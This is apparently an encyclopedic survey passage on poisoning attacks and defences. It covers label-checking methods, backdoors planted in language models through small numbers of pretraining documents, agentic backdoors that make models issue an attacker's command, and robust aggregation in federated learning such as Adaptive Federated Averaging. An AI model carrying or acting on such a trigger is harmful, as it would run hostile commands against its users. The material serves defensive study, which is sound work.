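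One of Dey and Islam's checks scores each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They cite the label sanitisation paper as an earlier use of this check, but they delete suspicious images instead of relabelling them and do not assume that any trusted data is available. They rated each check by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned example a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for guessing.

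For an attack that labelled dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored 0.546 on features from the poisoned network and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without those labels. The poisoned network had learned to group the mislabelled dogs with the cats, so their neighbours no longer revealed the wrong labels. When Dey and Islam trained the same type of network on clean labels as a control, the check scored 0.995 on its features, so the low score came from the poisoned labels and not from the type of network. The 2018 tests had avoided this problem because their features did not depend on the labels.

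A high AUROC did not guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each check, retrained the network and measured how often the backdoor still worked. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, scored 0.959, but the backdoor still worked on 67.3% of dogs. A check that compares each image with the average of its class scored slightly lower, at 0.951, but cut the backdoor's success rate to 25.7%. The neighbour check scored higher than both, yet the backdoor still worked 53.6% of the time. AUROC reflects the whole ranking from most to least suspicious, but the defender deletes only the top few per cent, so a check can rank most images well and still leave poison in the training data. The 2018 papers avoided this problem by reporting the error of the retrained classifier.

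The neighbour check did have the advantage of being harder to evade. When an attacker chose flips to evade the class-average check, that check caught 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check caught 58.5%. An attacker who targeted the neighbour check directly had only five flips that could stay below its threshold, compared with 579 for the class-average check. However, switching to a check that the attacker had not targeted did not reliably make the retrained model safer.

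Dey and Islam tested only one data set, one type of network and one working trigger. DINOv2 was also trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10, and they did not test whether its features would be as useful for other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

### Training set size and backdoors in language models

Poisoning has since become a concern with large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger training set does not protect these models against a simple backdoor, so pGAN's result on training set size does not apply to every kind of attack. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

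The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, but mixed in a fixed number of poisoned documents: 100, 250 or 500. These were meant to implant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 100 documents failed to implant it, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

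In the pGAN experiment, by contrast, the number of poisoned images grew from 200 to 2,000 along with the training set, and the damage still shrank. The attacks had different goals, which probably explains much of the difference. To raise the overall error, poison has to outweigh the genuine examples on ordinary inputs, so each additional genuine example makes this harder. A backdoor only has to connect a rare trigger with some behaviour. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the connection.

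A closer comparison with pGAN is an attack that makes a language model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training data grew. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

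where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. In a standard smooth model of learning, a would be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, but the damage still depended on the share of poison. Halder and colleagues also needed larger shares than researchers use for backdoors.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic cautioned that the 250-document result might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

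Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, a much larger share than in the 2025 study, and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. In 32 attempts per test prompt, their 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, and the largest still issued the command in some cases when the poisoned share was 0.0005%.

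The 2018 defences are hard to apply in this setting because most of the text has no class labels to check. Developers filter web pages for quality, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that injecting text into pages did not affect how a filtering pipeline rated their quality. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary technical prose, which is as hard to filter out as the plausible images of ankle boots that pGAN generated.

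## Adaptive Federated Averaging: learning with unreliable participants

A server in federated learning has to judge clients by their updates alone, so it cannot apply outlier filters or label sanitisation to their training data. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) proposed Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA) in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*. The server compares each update with the average, discards those that differ too much from it, and keeps a record of how reliable each client has been.

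### Why a plain average fails

In the standard method, federated averaging, the server averages the parameters that the clients send back after training, giving more weight to clients with more data. A single client can move this average to any value. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data and nine of them send the value 1 for some parameter. The tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. A hardware fault could do the same damage, so researchers use the term Byzantine client for any client that may send arbitrary updates, whether through fault or malice.

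Muñoz-González and his colleagues compared AFA with two alternatives to the plain average. One, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. In the example, the median is 1 whatever the tenth client sends. But this rule ignores how much data each client has, and it requires computing many medians for a large network.

Multi-Krum compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and m is the largest number that might be bad. With ten clients and up to three bad ones, it uses the five nearest neighbours. The server then averages the updates with the lowest totals. It has to choose m in advance and measure the distance between every pair of updates, or 4,950 pairs for 100 clients.

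### How AFA judges an update

AFA begins each round with a weighted average,

w = Σ pₖnₖwₖ / Σ pₖnₖ,

where wₖ stands for the parameters from client k, nₖ for its number of training examples and pₖ for its reliability score, which lies between 0 and 1. The server then computes the cosine similarity sₖ between each client's parameters and the average. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

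Next, the server finds the mean, the median and the standard deviation σ of these similarities. If the mean is below the median, some unusually low values are probably pulling it down, so the server discards every update with

sₖ < median − ξσ.

Otherwise AFA discards updates with sₖ > median + ξσ. A high similarity can be suspicious because an enormous update dominates the average and so resembles it more closely than the honest updates do. Attackers can fool a rule based only on direction by changing the size of their updates, according to *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023). AFA's check for high similarities gives some protection, mainly against updates large enough to dominate the average.

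The server discards any outliers, recomputes the average from the remaining updates, and repeats the check until it finds no more outliers. Muñoz-González and colleagues set ξ to 2 for the first pass and raised it by 0.5 for each later pass to avoid discarding too many good updates.

Suppose seven good clients have a similarity of 0.95 and three bad ones have 0.15. The mean is 0.71, the median 0.95 and σ 0.367. The cut-off is therefore 0.95 − 2 × 0.367, or about 0.22, and the server discards all three bad updates. The margin is small because the bad updates increase σ. If ξ were 2.5, as in the second pass, the cut-off would be about 0.03 and the server would keep all three.

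### The reliability score

The score pₖ is an estimate of how often a client sends good updates. The paper describes the model behind it as a hidden Markov model, but in practice the server only has to count. It starts with a Beta(3, 3) distribution, which is symmetrical around one half. After g good and b bad updates, the distribution is Beta(3 + g, 3 + b), and the score is its mean:

pₖ = (3 + g) / (6 + g + b).

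A new client therefore starts with a score of 0.5. Five good updates raise it to 8/11 (0.73), and five bad ones lower it to 3/11 (0.27).

AFA permanently blocks a client once the probability that fewer than half of its updates are good reaches a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.95. Under the Beta distribution, this probability is 0.945 after five bad updates in a row and 0.967 after six. Blocking should therefore take at least six rounds, but the paper gives the minimum as five and reports many clients blocked in exactly five. The researchers may have rounded 0.945 up or counted the rounds from zero. One passage gives the threshold as 0.5, which must be a mistake, because a single bad update brings the probability to 0.656.

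The score gives old and recent updates equal weight. A client that has sent 50 good updates would have to send more than 50 bad ones before AFA blocked it, although the server could still discard the bad ones each round. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) also used each client's probability of being honest, but designed their method for attacks whose extent may change over time.

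### The 2019 experiments

Muñoz-González and colleagues trained neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a spam dataset. They divided the data equally among 10 or 100 clients, made 30% of the clients bad, and averaged the results over ten random splits. In separate tests, the bad clients sent random parameters, trained on data with every label set to zero, or trained on inputs with added noise.

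Random parameters raised plain averaging's error on MNIST to about 90%, while AFA's error stayed at 3% with ten clients. The difference between AFA and the other robust rules was clearer under label flipping. The table gives the test error.

| Rule | MNIST, 10 clients, no attack | MNIST, 10 clients, flipped labels | MNIST, 100 clients, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, no attack | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, flipped labels |
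|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.56% | 8.48% | 90.20% | 30.11% | 72.75% |
| AFA | 2.80% | 2.96% | 3.98% | 31.94% | 33.14% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.82% | 11.55% | 7.32% | 32.61% | 43.99% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.96% | 78.98% | 4.62% | 53.34% | 58.33% |

With 100 clients, plain averaging produced a model that apparently classified every digit as zero, since about 9.8% of the test images are zeros. Multi-Krum worked with 100 clients but failed with ten, though its error with ten varied widely between splits. In the 32 combinations of data, number of clients and type of fault, AFA was significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and worse in one. It was better than the median in 20 and worse in two.

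The comparison may have been unfair to Multi-Krum, whose error on CIFAR-10 was over 50% even without an attack. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) reached 75.4% accuracy with Multi-Krum and 73.2% with AFA on the same data and type of network. Their training set-up was different, but their result suggests that the high error in 2019 was not inherent to Multi-Krum.

AFA also combined updates much faster than the median or Multi-Krum. With 100 honest clients on MNIST, the server took 0.35 seconds per round with AFA, 3.68 with the median, 4.51 with Multi-Krum and 0.03 with plain averaging. Blocking clients also reduces traffic, by 28.5% if the server drops 30% of them after five of 100 rounds.

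On three of the four data sets, AFA blocked every bad client. On CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20% of the noisy clients with ten clients in total, and 2.7% with 100. Missing the rest did no visible harm, because the noise barely affected the shared model. Plain averaging, which blocks no clients, did about as well with the noisy clients as without them.

### Limits of the design

AFA assumes that more than half of the clients are good. If most are bad, the median similarity may belong to a bad client, and the server may discard good updates instead.

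The equal division of data also made the test easier. AFA gives more weight to clients with more data, which its designers presented as an advantage over Multi-Krum and the median, but with equal shares the test could not show whether this helps. The clients' data were also drawn at random from the same collection, whereas in practice a hospital with unusual patients may send unusual updates, and AFA could permanently block it because of them.

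*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out another limitation, that a server using this method must be able to see or approximate each client's parameters. This conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that protects privacy by revealing only the clients' combined update to the server. Multi-Krum and the median have the same problem because they also compare individual updates.

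Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA only against bad clients that did not try to avoid detection. They acknowledged that subtler attacks might still get past it, and left targeted attacks and backdoors to future work.

### Attackers who adapt

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested what happens when they do. The attackers, who controlled 20% of the clients, estimated what an honest update would look like and shifted their own updates away from it in a harmful direction, as far as the server's rule allowed. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the attackers knew both the rule and the honest clients' updates. Purchase is a collection of shopping records, and FEMNIST contains handwriting from 3,400 people, each of whom is a separate client.

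| Data and model | AFA | Multi-Krum | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 2.5 | 18.6 | 4.4 |
| Purchase, fully connected network | 3.4 | 21.4 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 42.3 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 47.0 | 36.8 | 40.9 |
| FEMNIST, convolutional network | 77.0 | 78.8 | 30.2 |

AFA was the most robust of the three on the two easier tasks and the least robust on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, where the clients' data differ most, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to under 8%. Attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates still reduced its accuracy there by up to 74 points. The 2019 results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of how well AFA withstands a capable attacker. However, controlling 20% of the clients would be very difficult in a system with millions of phones.

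Later comparisons that include AFA give mixed results. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) used 50 clients with unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. When a quarter of the clients were malicious, AFA kept about 69% accuracy under every attack, while plain averaging fell as low as 49%. None of these attacks was tailored to AFA. When half the clients were malicious, which is outside the conditions AFA was designed for, its accuracy dropped to between 10% and 18% under attacks that altered the updates directly, slightly worse than plain averaging. The paper's own defence kept about 64%, but it uses confidence scores that the clients compute themselves, so it depends on attackers reporting theirs honestly.

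Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, added AFA to a system in which clients send rankings of a network's connections instead of numerical parameters. When 20% of clients were malicious, their attack reduced the model's accuracy by 59% on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. Without AFA, the reductions were 56% and 72%, so AFA gave no protection.

Multi-Krum and the median are still common baselines. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for testing robust federated learning that includes both rules but not AFA. Neither rule is consistently better. In one test in *XFED* (2026) with 100 clients, however, the most damaging of eight attacks reduced accuracy by 17.6 points with Multi-Krum and 37.1 with the median. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a test with six clients,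 two of them attackers working together. The prediction error was 20.8 with Krum, the version of Multi-Krum that selects a single update, and 37.3 with the median.

Researchers can also strengthen an existing aggregation rule instead of replacing it. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), one attack raised the error rate of the median rule to 58%, but adding a method called FoundationFL reduced it to 11%.

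Such rankings depend heavily on which attacks the researchers choose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that researchers usually test a defence in isolation against only a few attacks. They built a benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. González and colleagues score each rule by its accuracy under the most damaging attack in a chosen set. This is close to the worst-case analysis that Muñoz-González called for in 2018, though any such set may omit a stronger attack.

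### Attacks through data alone

The attackers in most of these studies can send any model update. A client that runs approved software may only be able to change its training data, which limits the updates it can produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while a typical network has far more parameters.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked how much this restriction helps the defender. They adapted gradient inversion, an existing technique for reconstructing private training data from its gradients. They started from a harmful gradient instead of a real one and searched for images that would produce a similar gradient.

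With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, poisoning 1% of the data made training collapse in three of four runs. Poisoning 5% also severely damaged a model protected by Multi-Krum. Bouaziz and colleagues described the attack as the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network useless. Earlier attacks, including Muñoz-González's in 2017 and 2019, had only reduced accuracy.

Data poisoning was still less reliable than sending harmful gradients directly. With Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each step, direct attacks reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Poisoned images mostly slowed training. With 20% poison, the best accuracy fell from 67% to about 62%, and reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four.

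The attackers also had the considerable advantage of seeing the current model and computing new poison at every training step, though they could not see the other participants' data. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test AFA. Its clients train for ten passes through their data before reporting back, so poison designed for a single step might work less well there.

### Learning without a server

Muñoz-González continued to work on unreliable participants after 2019. His publications from this period include FedRAD (2021), a robust method that uses distillation, and *Security and Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2022 book chapter with Ambrish Rawat, Giulio Zizzo and Muhammad Zaid Hameed. He then developed SparSFA (2023) with Hameed and three earlier collaborators, Wang, Eklund and Raza. SparSFA is a method for peer-to-peer federated learning designed to be robust while reducing communication.

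In peer-to-peer learning, participants exchange updates directly with their neighbours, and no central server records everyone's behaviour. Even if most participants are honest, some may have mostly bad neighbours. For example, if 30% of participants are bad and each has three randomly chosen neighbours, about 22% of participants will have at least two bad neighbours.
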